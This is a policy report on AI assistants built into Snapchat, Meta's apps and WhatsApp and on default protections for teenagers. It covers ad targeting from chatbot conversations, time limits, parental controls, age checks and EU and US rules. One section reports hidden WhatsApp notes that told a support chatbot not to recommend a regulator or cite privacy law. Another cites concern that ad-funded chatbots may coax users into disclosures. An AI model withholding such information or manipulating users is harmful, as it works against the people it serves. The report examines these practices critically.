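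Microsoft Advertising told advertisers in 2023 that the sponsored links in Snap's My AI would not appear to users under 18. Snap lists users' age brackets among the data its partners receive, which suggests that a 15-year-old's message can still reach an advertising company even if the teenager sees no ad. In its final risk assessment, Snap rated the risk that My AI would show teenagers unsuitable content, including ads, as high before its safeguards and medium after them. That rating is hard to reconcile with showing teenagers no ads at all, unless Snap was thinking mainly of other content.

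The exclusion also covers only the links inside My AI's replies. Snap extracts keywords from users' messages to My AI to help choose ads across the whole of Snapchat. Its privacy page, *My AI*, says that it uses what people share with the chatbot to personalise their experience, "including ads". It doesn't use private messages between friends for this purpose. If a teenager asks both a friend and My AI about trainers, Snap may use only the message to My AI for advertising, even though both chats appear in the same list.

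In its *Privacy Policy* (2026), in force since 21 September, Snap says it "may" limit how it uses some information about users under 18, but gives no details of the limits. However, Naidu (2026), in *Snapchat clarifies activity tracking for personalising ads*, reports that Snap will not use inferences about teenagers' interests, gender or friends' interests for their ads in the EU, the UK, Norway and Switzerland. Teenagers there may therefore have more protection than those in the US.

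Snapchat personalises ads by default, though users can ask for less personalised ads in its settings. The Utah Division of Consumer Protection alleges that few users under 18 have opted out of ads based on their activity, although the figure is blacked out in the public complaint. Research on defaults would predict a low opt-out rate, so the rate doesn't show that teenagers are happy with the ads.

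Microsoft told advertisers that they were getting over 15% more mobile views on average than a year earlier, at the same or a lower cost per sale. The figure covers Microsoft's own sites and its partners' sites, so it does not show how much Snapchat contributed.

In April 2026, Snap introduced another type of ad in the chat feed, which lets users talk to a brand's own chatbot (Çelebi, 2026, *Snap launches AI chatbot ads inside direct messages*). Snap's chief executive, Evan Spiegel, called this proof that "chat can be monetized" in a way that suits Snapchat.

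### How Meta uses conversations with its assistant

On 1 October 2025, Meta announced that it would use people's conversations with Meta AI and its other AI features to choose the posts and ads they see in its apps. Meta (2025) gave the example of a user who chats about hiking and then sees hiking groups, friends' posts about trails or ads for boots. The change took effect on 16 December 2025, and Meta does not use earlier conversations for this purpose.

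Meta said it would not show people ads based on conversations about their religious or philosophical beliefs, political views, sexual orientation, health, racial or ethnic origin, or trade union membership. It did not explicitly extend this exclusion to recommended posts, so a teenager who asks the assistant about dieting might not see diet ads as a result but could still see more posts about dieting.

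Users can hide ads on particular topics or block individual advertisers, but they cannot stop Meta from using their conversations with its assistant to target ads, as MacRumors (2025) explains. The only way to avoid this is not to write to the assistant. Meta combines WhatsApp users' conversations with the assistant with data from its other apps only if they have added WhatsApp to a shared Accounts Center. The ad targeting did not apply in the EU, the UK or South Korea, according to The Independent's *Meta to target ads based on your conversations with its AI chatbot*.

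Meta did not mention users under 18 in its announcement. When Fortune asked about young people, a spokesperson said that teenagers start with the strictest setting for sensitive content and that this also applies to AI (Roytburg, 2025, *Meta just tied your private AI chats to its ad business*). The reply covers what teenagers see, but not whether Meta uses their conversations.

Meta announced in January 2023 that it would use only age and location to choose ads for teenagers. If that rule still holds, a teenager's conversations with Meta AI should not affect which ads they see, though they could affect which posts and videos Instagram recommends. Those recommendations also earn Meta money, because teenagers who find more to watch see more ads.

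In May 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that Meta AI would eventually bring in money through ads or subscriptions. That October, Meta said it would not put ads inside conversations with the assistant. But Instagram's revised privacy policy leaves room for ads in the assistant, because it allows Meta to use information from across its products to personalise ads in its AI features (Naidu, 2025, *Instagram begins use of AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*).

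### Training data, time and a head start

The same revision allows Meta to use posts, comments and conversations with its AI to develop that AI. Snap also uses conversations with My AI to improve the chatbot's answers. A company that builds AI products can learn from these conversations what people ask in everyday life and which answers they follow up or abandon, even if the users never click on an ad.

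WhatsApp collects information about how people use the assistant as well as what they write. Duong (2026) reports in *WhatsApp collects more data from customer support and the official chatbot* that, since March 2026, WhatsApp's policy for Ireland has stated that using the chatbot sends usage and troubleshooting information to Meta. Usage records could help Meta decide where to place the assistant and when to suggest it.

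Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, told Fortune that linking chats to advertising gives Meta a stronger reason to keep people talking. She also suggested that a chatbot might begin to encourage people to disclose things that make them easier to target. She was reasoning from incentives and offered no measurements. Her arguments are plausible for an operator that earns more from each extra message, but a long conversation that brings in no advertising could lose money, because each reply costs something to produce.

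Competitors have also treated a place in a messaging app as valuable. OpenAI put ChatGPT on WhatsApp in December 2024 and added voice messages, image uploads and image generation over the next six months, according to BGR's *Meta Wants AIs Like ChatGPT Gone From Your WhatsApp Chats*. OpenAI did this even though ChatGPT already had its own app. Meta AI kept its default place in WhatsApp even after the European Commission ordered Meta to let rivals back in.

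### What companies will pay to be the default

Payments between companies are a better guide to what a default is worth than an operator's own description. The best-known buyer is Google, which paid Apple about $20 billion for 2022, according to court documents from the US government's antitrust case against Google. The payment was a share of the advertising revenue from searches in Safari, Apple's browser, where Google was the preset search engine.

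Google paid to be the default even though most people prefer its search engine. In the search-engine experiment, researchers estimated that Google would lose far more users if Bing were the default everywhere than if people were asked to choose. A company with a popular product may therefore pay mainly to stop a rival from becoming the default.

In November 2025, Perplexity agreed to pay Snap $400 million in cash and shares over a year to have its AI search engine built into Snapchat's chat interface from 2026. According to Bloomberg's *Snap Shares Surge on $400 Million Perplexity AI Deal* (2025), My AI would remain, and Spiegel spoke of opening Snapchat to more AI partners.

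Snapchat had 443 million daily users in late 2024, so Perplexity's payment to Snap would have been about 90 cents per daily user for the year. Snap's revenue at that time was about $3 per daily user each quarter, or $12 a year. The payment would have added roughly 7 or 8% to that. If only one daily user in 20 had started using Perplexity, the company would have paid about $18 for each one who did, so its return depended heavily on people using a search engine they had not asked for.

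Snap tested Perplexity with some users but did not release it to everyone. Early in 2026, Snap said the two companies had yet to agree on a broader release, and in May it disclosed that they had "amicably ended the relationship". Quartz (2026) reported that Snap's second-quarter forecast included no revenue from the deal.

Perplexity said the planned feature was "not the right fit for each company's product goals", as quoted in Engadget's *Snap's $400 million deal with Perplexity is dead*. The companies settled on confidential terms, so outsiders do not know whether too few people used the feature in the trial, the companies disagreed about its placement, or Perplexity decided the price was too high. The $400 million Perplexity once agreed to pay is therefore much weaker evidence of a market price than Google's repeated payments to Apple.

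A default search engine is probably worth more than a default chatbot, because the chatbot earns nothing from people who never write to it.

### A simple model of the incentive

Let *D* be the number of people who use the assistant only because it is the default, *v* the amount each of them is worth to the operator in a year, and *C* the yearly cost of making the assistant the default. The operator gains from the default if *D* × *v* is greater than *C*.

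The gain from building in an assistant by default excludes people who would have turned it on anyway, because the operator would earn from them under opt-in too. The default also brings computing costs, legal risk and annoyed users, and the operator gives up any money it could have made by selling the position to another company. Perplexity, for example, offered Snap $400 million for a place in Snapchat's chat interface, which showed how much such a position could be worth.

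The default serves users if those same *D* people, in total, gain more from the assistant than they lose. The operator can profit from the default even if they don't.

Suppose that an operator presets an assistant for a million adults and, separately, for a million teenagers. All the numbers here are invented. In each group the default creates 400,000 users worth £2 each, and costs £300,000. The operator gains £500,000 from each group (400,000 × £2 − £300,000). The users fall into three kinds:

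| Default-induced users | Gain or loss for each | Adults | Teenagers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find it useful | +£5 | 150,000 | 150,000 |
| Try it and find it a minor nuisance | −£0.50 | 240,000 | 210,000 |
| Come to rely on it to their cost | −£20 | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| Total for all 400,000 | | +£430,000 | −£155,000 |

The adults gain £430,000 in total, so their interests match the operator's. The teenagers lose £155,000 because a larger minority of them have serious problems, even though just as many find the assistant useful and the operator earns the same amount.

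The gap widens if people who rely on the assistant also write more, providing more data and seeing more ads. If each of these users is worth £6 to the operator instead of £2, its gain rises to £540,000 for the adults and £660,000 for the teenagers, so it would earn more from the teenagers, the group that loses.

Young users could widen the gap in practice. Relying on an assistant for homework may do more harm at 14, when a person is still learning to write and reason, than at 40. A habit formed at 13 also has more years to earn a platform money. Utah argues that children are valuable to advertisers partly because they influence what parents and younger siblings buy.

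Teenagers may also be less able to judge what they are giving up. In its final assessment of My AI, Snap rated the risk that users aged 13 to 17 would not understand what it did with their data. It rated this risk as high without its safeguards and low with them. The ICO did not test whether teenagers understood the notices Snap relied on.

Restrictions on advertising weaken the incentive to preset the assistant for teenagers, because a teenager who sees fewer ads is worth less to the operator. If each teenager in the example were worth only 50p a year, the preset would bring in £200,000, less than its cost, and the operator would have no immediate reason to include them. It might still do so to win future customers, or because one design for everyone is simpler.

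The model does not show how large any of these numbers are. Nobody has published an estimate of what teenagers gain or lose when they use an assistant only because it is on by default, though the platforms have the data to make one.

### What limits the gain

Some people who use an assistant only because it is built in do benefit, because they get a useful free tool they would never have looked for. Snap argues that advertising pays for this kind of access. In its explanation of personalised ads, it tells users that it could not keep Snapchat free without them, because advertisers pay far more to reach people who are likely to be interested.

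That argument is reasonable for the app as a whole, but it does not show that Snap needs data from My AI. Snapchat was free and carried ads for years before it had a chatbot. Snap could also fund My AI with contextual ads, which are based on the user's current question, without using the conversations to personalise ads elsewhere.

Legal risk can change the operator's calculation. In the example, a 5% yearly chance of a £10 million penalty would add £500,000 to the expected yearly cost and cancel the gain from the teenagers. Although Meta's agreement with US attorneys general was mainly about social media, its value of about $18 billion shows how large such costs can become.

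However, these costs come late. Utah sued Snap more than two years after My AI's full release, and the case is still undecided. An operator that expects to settle, or to pay a penalty years from now, may give that cost little weight against immediate revenue.

Competition pushes platforms to make their assistants good, because a teenager who dislikes Meta AI can open ChatGPT, as most teenage chatbot users already do. It probably puts less pressure on platforms to stop including an assistant by default, because leaving Instagram or Snapchat means leaving friends who use the app, and few people would do that over an icon they can ignore.

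### Instructions that users cannot see

Bad publicity can also restrain an operator, but only for conduct that outsiders can see. Users normally see an assistant's replies but not the instructions behind them. In October 2026, WhatsApp accidentally made some of those instructions public.

Dan Saltman, founder of Redact, which sells tools for deleting social media posts, read all 545 pages linked from WhatsApp's help centre. He found 102 blocks of text on 80 of them that were in the pages' code but invisible on screen. WIRED reported the discovery on 19 October, after checking archived copies of the pages. One block, on the page about deleting an account, contained an instruction for a chatbot not to recommend contacting a data protection authority or other regulator.

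Another note, on the page about reporting and blocking people, applied when a user mentioned lawyers, courts or legal action. It told the chatbot not to cite or interpret privacy laws such as the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, even if the user asked about them directly. Yet Saltman (2026) points out in *WhatsApp's Hidden Notes Told AI Not to Recommend a Regulator* that WhatsApp's European privacy policy tells people they can complain to a regulator and names the law that gives them that right.

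WhatsApp said the notes were meant for its support chatbot and had appeared in the pages because of a bug, which it had fixed. A spokesperson told WIRED that the company wants the chatbot to help with WhatsApp's features and not to give legal advice, according to InternetUA's *Скандальний злив коду* (2026). The bug explains why outsiders could read the notes but not why WhatsApp wrote them. Avoiding legal advice is a sensible reason for a chatbot not to interpret the GDPR, but a weaker reason not to mention a regulator, since naming a complaints body is not legal advice.

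The notes show that an operator can instruct a chatbot to leave out information that would help a user against the operator, and that the user would have no way of noticing. But they concern the bot that answers messages to WhatsApp Support, not Meta AI, the assistant built into the app. They do not show whether Meta AI has similar instructions, how often the support bot followed its own, or whether anyone failed to complain as a result. They also do not specifically concern young users or advertising. Cornelißen (2026) observes in *WhatsApp-Bot sollte Aufsicht verschweigen* that most of the 102 notes were harmless. Some explained that refunds for a paid version of WhatsApp go through the app store.

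## Default time limits, teen accounts and parental controls

Operators turn on some restrictions for teenagers by default, just as they do with products. TikTok gives users under 18 a daily time limit, and Instagram puts them in restricted accounts. Both Instagram and Snapchat also offer supervision tools, which parents have to turn on. Most of these measures concern feeds and messages, not AI assistants, but they are the best evidence of what a regulator could achieve by requiring certain defaults for minors.

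### TikTok's 60-minute limit

In March 2023 TikTok announced a default limit of 60 minutes a day for all minors' accounts. Teenagers who reach it have to enter a passcode to keep watching, which TikTok called an "active decision" (Fortune, 2023). For children under 13, a parent has to set or enter the passcode, which allows 30 more minutes.

TikTok's 60-minute limit made almost no difference to how long teenagers watched. OPB's *States probed TikTok for years* (2024) reported from internal company documents that, in TikTok's own tests, average use fell from about 108.5 minutes a day to about 107, or 1.4%. If the limit had stopped everyone at 60 minutes, the average would have fallen by at least 48 minutes.

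People can keep a preset pension or search engine by doing nothing, but teenagers who reach TikTok's time limit have to decide whether to stop. They decide while they are already watching, and they can continue by entering a code they hold themselves. The default was in effect a daily prompt to choose, and teenagers evidently tended to keep watching.

TikTok may not have wanted a stronger limit. Kentucky's lawsuit alleges that the company measured the feature's success in three ways, none of which was reducing teenagers' screen time, according to ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform*. The first was "improving public trust in the TikTok platform via media coverage". The state also alleges that TikTok planned to "revisit the design" if the limit cut teenagers' use by more than 10%, or about 11 minutes a day. OPB quotes a project manager who wrote, "Our goal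 is not to reduce the time spent." The states chose these extracts, and one manager's message is not company policy, but a plan to revisit the limit for cutting use too much would be hard to explain if TikTok had meant it to work.

Teenagers can see that such limits are weak. In the think-aloud sessions with 11 teenagers, Dong and colleagues found that most expected a screen-time setting to remind them, not stop them, although one thought TikTok's would lock the app. Another snoozed a break reminder during the session and kept scrolling. A 17-year-old said that "if there's a screen time then it should hold", called the limit "very easy to ignore" and explained that "they want you to stay in the platform". He and the others still kept using the apps. The researchers conclude that making settings clearer may not help much, because these teenagers seldom changed what they did after recognising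 that a setting was weak.

Dong and colleagues also cite two studies of adults that suggest what might work better. In one, changes to the Twitter feed gave people a greater sense of control, but usage dashboards and prompts to close Twitter did not. In the other, a randomised experiment on Netflix, people watched less per day and in shorter sessions when the researchers turned off autoplay, which starts the next episode automatically. With autoplay off, viewing stops unless the viewer chooses to continue, whereas a dismissible time limit still requires the viewer to decide to stop.

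### Instagram's reminders, before and after the default

In 2021 Instagram introduced Take a Break, a pop-up message suggesting that users pause after a fixed time, and in 2023 it added Quiet Mode, which silences notifications. Teenagers had to turn both on. SBS's *Meta touted its teen safety tool* reports that uptake was 1.8% for Take a Break and 8.7% for Quiet Mode, according to internal documents that emerged in August 2026, when four US states took Meta to trial in California.

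Meta had publicly given a very different number in a 2021 blog post, where Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, wrote that more than 90% of teenagers who set the reminders kept them on. Both figures can be correct. If 18 teenagers in 1,000 turn on a reminder and 90% of them keep it, about 16 in 1,000 have it. Mosseri agreed in court that parents had no way of knowing how few teenagers used the reminders, Michigan Public reported in *Instagram head Adam Mosseri testifies in defense of Meta* (2026).

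Mosseri also testified that Meta turned on Take a Break by default for all teen accounts in late 2024, which in his view made the early figures "entirely moot". A lawyer for Colorado replied that the states had already sued by then. The default solved the problem of uptake, since teenagers no longer had to find the setting. It probably did less to reduce the time they spent on the app, because they could still dismiss the message, and TikTok's experience suggests that many would.

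Quiet Mode might have had a larger effect as a default, because it works without any response from the teenager. George Volichenko, a data scientist who worked on Instagram's safety features, testified that Meta's leadership did not approve turning it on by default for younger teenagers. He said that turning the safety features on by default would have had a "notable negative impact" on engagement. His testimony concerns what Meta expected, and it was never tested by a verdict because Meta settled during the trial, denying the allegations and admitting no wrongdoing (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*). Still, a company that expects a safety default to reduce engagement has a reason to leave it off. An operator that profits from an assistant has a similar incentive to keep the assistant on by default.

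### Teen Accounts: most stayed, and many tools failed

Instagram's Teen Accounts are private by default. They limit who can send messages, filter sensitive content, remind teenagers to leave after 60 minutes and mute notifications between 10 pm and 7 am. Teenagers under 16 need a parent's permission to loosen these settings. Those aged 16 and 17 can loosen them themselves, unless a parent has turned on supervision.

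According to Meta, 97% of teenagers aged 13 to 15 kept the default restrictions. Louisiana Radio Network reported the figure from a company spokesperson, who put the number of active Teen Accounts at 54 million. The share is far higher than for any of the tools that teenagers had to turn on, but it includes teenagers who were content with the restrictions, never thought about them, did not want to ask a parent, or asked and were refused. Most 16- and 17-year-olds do not need permission to change the settings, so the share of them who kept the defaults would help to separate the effect of the default from the effect of requiring permission.

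An independent test in 2025 reached a much less favourable conclusion about the tools themselves. Fairplay's *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025) describes how Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, and the research group Cybersecurity for Democracy tested 47 of the 53 safety features that Meta listed for Instagram. In March and again in June and July, they set up accounts as teenagers, supervising parents and hostile strangers, left the teenage accounts on their default settings, and recorded what happened on screen.

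They gave each feature one of three ratings:

| Rating | Meaning | Features |
|---|---|---|
| Red | No longer available, or easy to get around in under three minutes | 30 (64%) |
| Yellow | Reduced harm but had serious limitations, such as being off by default | 9 (19%) |
| Green | Worked as described | 8 (17%) |

Some of the protections that failed were central promises of Teen Accounts. In March, an adult account could message a teenager who did not follow it, a fault that Meta appears to have fixed before the later tests. Hidden Words, a filter for abusive comments and messages, let insults through without a warning. Instagram also encouraged teenagers to follow adults they did not know, and those adults could message the teenagers who followed them.

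Meta's 97% and Fairplay's 64% are compatible because Meta counted the teenagers who kept their settings, while Béjar and the researchers checked what the settings did. If 970 of 1,000 teenagers keep a filter that catches only 20 of every 100 abusive comments, 97% have kept the default, but they still see most of the abuse. Teenagers also have less reason to ask a parent to lift a restriction if they can get around it in three minutes.

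Fairplay campaigns for stricter laws on social media, and it rates tools strictly. Finding one way around a tool was enough for a red rating, even if few teenagers would discover it. The researchers did not measure how often teenagers encounter harm, and say so. Meta's spokesman Andy Stone said the report misrepresented how the tools worked, and that teenagers with these protections saw less sensitive content, had less unwanted contact and spent less time on Instagram at night, according to tech360.tv. Those improvements could be real even if most of the 47 tools were faulty, since a few effective defaults may produce most of the benefit.

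Later evidence has not settled the argument. Meta's *New 13+ Content Settings for Teen Accounts Expanding Globally* (2026) reports that Alice, a company Meta asked to test the newer settings, found 68% less mature content on default Teen Accounts than on a leading competitor's version for teenagers. Alice used Meta's own guidelines to decide what counted as mature. The comparison suggests that Instagram filtered content better than its rival, but it does not show how much still got through or cover messages from strangers. In the same month Duffy (2026), in *More than half of social media child safety features aren’t working*, reported another unfavourable assessment, of social media companies more generally.

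### Supervision that parents have to turn on

Parental supervision lets an adult make decisions, but only after the adult sets it up. In February 2024, Snap's chief executive told US senators that about 200,000 parents used Family Center, Snapchat's supervision tool, and about 400,000 teenagers had linked their accounts (Spiegel, 2024, *Questions for the Record for Mr. Evan Spiegel*). Snapchat averaged about 60 million daily users aged 13 to 17 worldwide in 2023, so roughly 0.7% of them had a linked account.

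The share of linked teenagers may have been higher in the United States. *Testimony of Evan Spiegel* (Spiegel, 2024) put the number of American teenagers on Snapchat at more than 20 million, so the share was at most 2% even if every linked teenager was American. These are the newest company figures that allow such a calculation, and uptake may have grown since. They date from the month in which Snap told the ICO that parents could turn off My AI through Family Center. At that time, the parents of about 99% of Snapchat's teenage users would first have had to set up supervision.

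It is harder to establish how many teen accounts on Instagram use parental controls. Asked in August 2026, Mosseri could not recall whether Meta had ever disclosed the share. That share matters for more than time limits. Instagram's alerts about self-harm searches reach only parents enrolled in supervision (Fortune, 2026), and most of Meta's parental controls for its AI assistant also require enrollment.

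Uptake is likely to be low because supervision requires several steps from both parent and teenager. For example, if half of parents know about the tool, a third of those send an invitation, and three in five of their children accept, only 10% of teenagers end up supervised. The families who complete these steps are also likely to be those where parents already take an interest in what their children do online.

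Settings that nobody can change apply even when a parent has never heard of Family Center, Snapchat's parental controls. Spiegel told the senators that friend lists were private for everyone, and that nobody could widen the contact settings beyond friends and phone contacts. Teenagers could change other defaults without a parent's knowledge or consent, and Snap had no data on how many did.

### Teenagers registered as adults

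A default for minors protects only users the operator recognises as minors. Children often join these apps before they are old enough, usually by giving a false date of birth. In a late 2025 survey, 84% of UK children aged 8 to 12 had used YouTube, Facebook, TikTok, Instagram or Snapchat in the previous month, according to Ofcom's *tech firms’ responses to our call for action to protect children* (2026). All five set a minimum age of 13 for ordinary accounts. However, YouTube allows younger children to use accounts supervised by a parent, and the figure includes these children, so not all of them had lied about their age.

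A false age given once can weaken the protections for years. If a 10-year-old claims to be 13 to join Instagram, the account's stated age will be 16 when the child is 13, and the child can then loosen the Teen Account settings without a parent. At 15, the stated age will be 18, and the child will leave Teen Accounts unless Meta detects the error. Children in this position are also missing from Meta's figure that 97% keep the default, which covers only accounts that Meta believes belong to 13- to 15-year-olds. If 300 of 1,000 teenagers in that age group had registered with ages that made them appear 16 or older, and 97% of the other 700 kept the default, only 679 of the 1,000 would have the full protection. The figure of 300 is invented, but any number of such false ages would have the same kind of effect.

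Operators have made it harder for users to change their stated age. Snap blocks users aged 13 to 17 from changing their birth year to an adult's, and Meta runs an extra check when, for example, a 15-year-old claims to be 35. Neither measure catches a child who gave a false age when signing up.

In March 2026, Ofcom wrote to the largest services asking for "highly effective age assurance", meaning checks that can establish whether a user is a child without relying on the date of birth they give. Snap promised to introduce such checks for all UK users and will use the results to apply default settings that stop adult strangers from contacting children. It began testing its new protections with the age information it already had. Ofcom expected Snap to finish by the end of the summer.

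Ofcom was much less satisfied with how Snapchat, TikTok, Facebook and Instagram keep out children under 13. It was not convinced that their promises would work, and told the government that Ofcom would need a clearer legal basis to force them to use strong checks for under-13s. The 2026 changes are therefore more likely to move a 14-year-old from adult settings into teenage ones than to keep a 10-year-old off the app. Moving teenagers into the right settings also matters for AI assistants, because My AI receives a signal that a user is under 18, and Meta trains its assistant to answer teenagers differently.

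As part of its August agreement with US attorneys general, Meta has promised better software for finding teenagers who gave an adult birthday. Meta also wants app stores to verify ages and pass the information to developers. That would spare each app from running its own checks, but would also move part of the responsibility from Meta to Apple and Google.

### Limits that only a parent can lift

Meta's agreement with the attorneys general combines features that earlier protections had separately. The daily limit is two hours on Instagram and Facebook together, and only a parent can lift it. By default, teenagers also cannot use the feeds between midnight and 6 am. Meta promises to count time on any additional accounts it detects, so opening a second account should not reset the limit.

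Parents have to set up supervision in Family Center, but the new limit applies unless a parent changes it. A teenager who wants more time therefore has to persuade a parent. However, some teenagers may lose access they would use well because a parent is absent, unwilling to discuss it or unsure how to change the setting.

The protections compare as follows:

| Protection | If nobody acts | Who can change it | Known result |
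|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok's limit, ages 13 to 17 | Teenager gets a prompt after 60 minutes | The teenager | Average use fell by 1.5 minutes a day |
| Take a Break as an opt-in tool | No reminder | The teenager | 1.8% used it |
| Teen Accounts, ages 13 to 15 | Restrictions stay on | A parent | 97% kept them, though many tools were faulty |
| Family Center | No supervision | Parent and teenager together | About 0.7% of daily teenage users, early 2024 |
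| Meta's agreed daily limit | Feeds stop after two hours | A parent | None published yet |

The results suggest that a protective default lasts when changing it takes real effort and needs approval from someone other than the teenager. The default also has to reach users who gave a false age and work once it is on. Meta's agreement also addresses whether the protections work, since an independent auditor will test the company's compliance every year for five years.

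How strict the limit is also matters. Teenagers in TikTok's test watched for less than two hours a day on average, so even a two-hour limit they could not bypass would not have affected a typical user. Meta argues that teenagers who reach a limit on one app move to another, and it will reduce its limit to one hour per app and extend its night block to run from 10 pm to 7 am only if TikTok and YouTube adopt similar rules. TikTok has since settled with Alabama, but Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, calls its product commitments "pretty weak" compared with Meta's. Texas, New Mexico and Florida did not join the Meta agreement.

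Other parts of the agreement leave the less protective option as the default. According to *Instagram implements algorithm opt-out for US teens* (Hutchinson, 2026), from December 2026 teenagers can choose a chronological feed of only the accounts they follow, and supervising parents can make it the default. Otherwise, teenagers keep the recommended feed. Meta will periodically remind them of the alternative, but the low uptake of Take a Break and the results for the active-choice group in the search-engine experiment both suggest that few will switch.

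Turning the assistant off by default for minors would be more like turning off autoplay on Netflix than like TikTok's time limit. Teenagers who did nothing would have no assistant, and the operator would not need to interrupt them to keep it off. The operator could still weaken this default by repeatedly inviting teenagers to turn the assistant on, since they could accept any invitation with a tap.

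## Rules that set the default for minors

In July 2025 the European Commission told social platforms to leave AI assistants off by default for minors and not to encourage minors to use them. Most laws and bills on minors and chatbots instead concern companions, harmful answers or parental controls, so an operator can obey them and still put a general assistant in every teenager's account.

### What the European Commission asks of platforms

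The Digital Services Act, the EU law under which the Commission is investigating X, requires online platforms open to minors to take proportionate measures for their privacy, safety and security. This duty, in Article 28, does not mention chatbots. The Commission explained how it interprets the duty in the European Commission's *Guidelines on measures to ensure a high level of privacy* (2025). It set five conditions for AI features built into a platform:

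- The features are "not activated automatically", and the operator does not encourage or entice minors to use them.
- The operator assesses the risks to minors before making them available.
- They are easy to turn off, and both minors and their guardians can opt out of chatbots.
- Chatbots do not appear prominently, and are not "part of suggested contacts or grouped with users the minor is connected to".
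- They "cannot be used to influence or nudge minors towards commercial content or purchases".

My AI's 2023 launch would have failed most of these tests because Snap placed it above users' friends, gave non-subscribers no way to remove it, and assessed its risks late.

The most important condition is the least precise, because the Commission does not define when an AI feature is "activated". Snap told the ICO that My AI was off by default because it collected no data until a user interacted with it. On that reading, an assistant could appear in every teenager's chat list and still count as off. The condition about prominence and contacts would prevent much of this. But the Commission presents it as an example under a different measure, which is to warn minors that a chatbot is not human and can be wrong, so an operator could argue that it carries less weight.

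The Commission also expects operators to describe any change to a default setting neutrally, warn minors about the consequences, and let them easily restore the default. It asks operators to follow the precautionary principle, which means acting on a reasonable sign of risk until evidence shows that a design is harmless. An operator therefore cannot defend an assistant that is on by default by saying that nobody has measured its effect on teenagers.

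The default-off condition was added after the May 2025 draft, according to *Protection of minors on online platforms*, a briefing by the law firm A&L Goodbody. In *Final DSA guidelines deliver historic win for children's rights online*, the children's rights group 5Rights Foundation credits its own campaigning for the stronger AI rules.

### A voluntary benchmark for a binding duty

The European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on the protection of minors* (2025) acknowledges that the guidelines are voluntary and that following them does not guarantee compliance. The duty in Article 28 is binding, however, and the Commission has committed to using the guidelines to judge whether platforms meet it. An operator that presets an assistant for minors is therefore not automatically breaking the law, but it would probably have to show that it protects them equally well in some other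 way. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what Article 28 means. Small companies are generally exempt from the duty.

WhatsApp's private chats probably fall outside the guidelines. Article 28 covers online platforms, which the Act defines as services that spread information to the public at a user's request, and the Act's preamble excludes private messaging. WhatsApp's Channels, which let people broadcast to followers, fit the definition. Meta AI appears on the main screen and in the search bar, which serve the whole app, so the Commission could argue that it is part of both the platform and the messenger. Meta could reply that the assistant belongs to the chats. No authority has ruled on this.

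The same argument is weaker for Snapchat, because its public videos and stories have already brought it under the Act's strictest tier. My AI is in the app's private messaging section, but the Commission's condition covers chatbots "grouped with" a minor's contacts, and Snap placed My AI with those contacts.

The Commission has since brought several cases about minors, but none that it has announced concerns an assistant's default setting. On 26 March 2026 it opened proceedings against Snapchat over the possible exposure of minors to grooming and to information about drugs (European Commission, *Commission investigates Snapchat's compliance with child protection rules*, 2026). Osborne's *EU Commission opens probe into Snapchat over suspected child protection failings* lists five subjects, which include inadequate default account settings but not Snapchat's chatbot, My AI. The Commission could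 presumably raise the chatbot as part of its case on default settings.

The Commission has also reached preliminary findings against TikTok, Instagram and Facebook, partly over features such as endless scrolling and autoplay. In *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (2026), the Center for Countering Digital Hate interprets these cases as a sign that the Commission is starting to use the guidelines as a practical test. If so, the condition on AI features could become enforceable without a new law. The guidelines' wording may change first, because the Commission was reviewing them in August 2026, according to Brandstätter's *Platforms set to see EU's full child-safety rulebook take shape by year-end* (2026).

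### Two EU proposals

On 17 September 2026 the Commission proposed the KIDS Act, which would turn much of this guidance into binding law. Children could open their own social media accounts only from the age of 15, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act*. Those aged 13 and 14 could have a "mini account" managed by a parent, with few contacts and an hour of use a day, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU proposes Kids Act banning social media for under-13s*. Platforms would have to show that their services are safe, and could be fined up to 6% of their turnover.

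Under Article 14 of the proposal, operators could not automatically activate or prominently display a chatbot in a social network, video platform or game (Roeingh, 2026, *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*). They also could not encourage minors to use it, and opting out would have to be easy. The rule applies to general chatbots as well as companions, so Meta could not avoid it by calling Meta AI an assistant. Article 14 does not list messaging apps, so it might remain unclear whether the rule covers WhatsApp.

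Article 14 would also forbid designs that simulate relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". The rule on activation would be much easier to enforce, because an inspector could register an account for a 15-year-old and see within a minute whether the assistant was there. Dependency may take months to appear, and Roeingh points out that the same design could affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently.

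By default, chatbots could not reuse what a minor had told them in earlier conversations, except where safety required it. My AI's "Memories" and Meta AI's record of personal details would therefore be off by default. The Commission is concerned that memory lets a chatbot accumulate sensitive information and reinforce harmful patterns. But Roeingh argues that memory can also protect a child, because a chatbot that forgets last night's mention of suicide lacks vital context today. The safety exception addresses that problem, but not the smaller inconvenience to a student who has to explain the same physics problem every evening.

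The Commission's other proposal, the Digital Fairness Act of 11 November 2026, would replace the EU's 2005 rules on unfair commercial practices and add nearly twenty obligations for digital services. It relies heavily on the KIDS Act to protect children (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). It would ban dark patterns and let users turn off addictive features such as endless scrolling (The Brussels Times, *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams*, 2026). A ban on dark patterns might stop operators from offering "maybe later" as the only way to refuse, and it would protect adults too. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) questions the proposal's scope and whether it can protect consumers adequately from AI agents. The European Parliament and the member states'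 governments still have to agree on both proposals, and either could change considerably.

### Laws and bills in the United States

California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, was an early state law on companion chatbots. It defines these as systems that give human-like answers and can meet a user's social needs by sustaining a relationship over many conversations. It excludes bots that companies use only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. Snapchat's My AI might well qualify as a companion chatbot, since users can name it and give it a personality, and Snap staff described it as a best friend. It is less clear whether Meta AI qualifies.

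Even if the law applies to a built-in assistant, it does not affect whether the assistant is on by default. When a company knows a user is a minor, it must tell them they are talking to AI, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take measures against sexually explicit material. Companies also need a procedure for users who mention suicide. The break reminder resembles Instagram's Take a Break message, which teenagers could dismiss.

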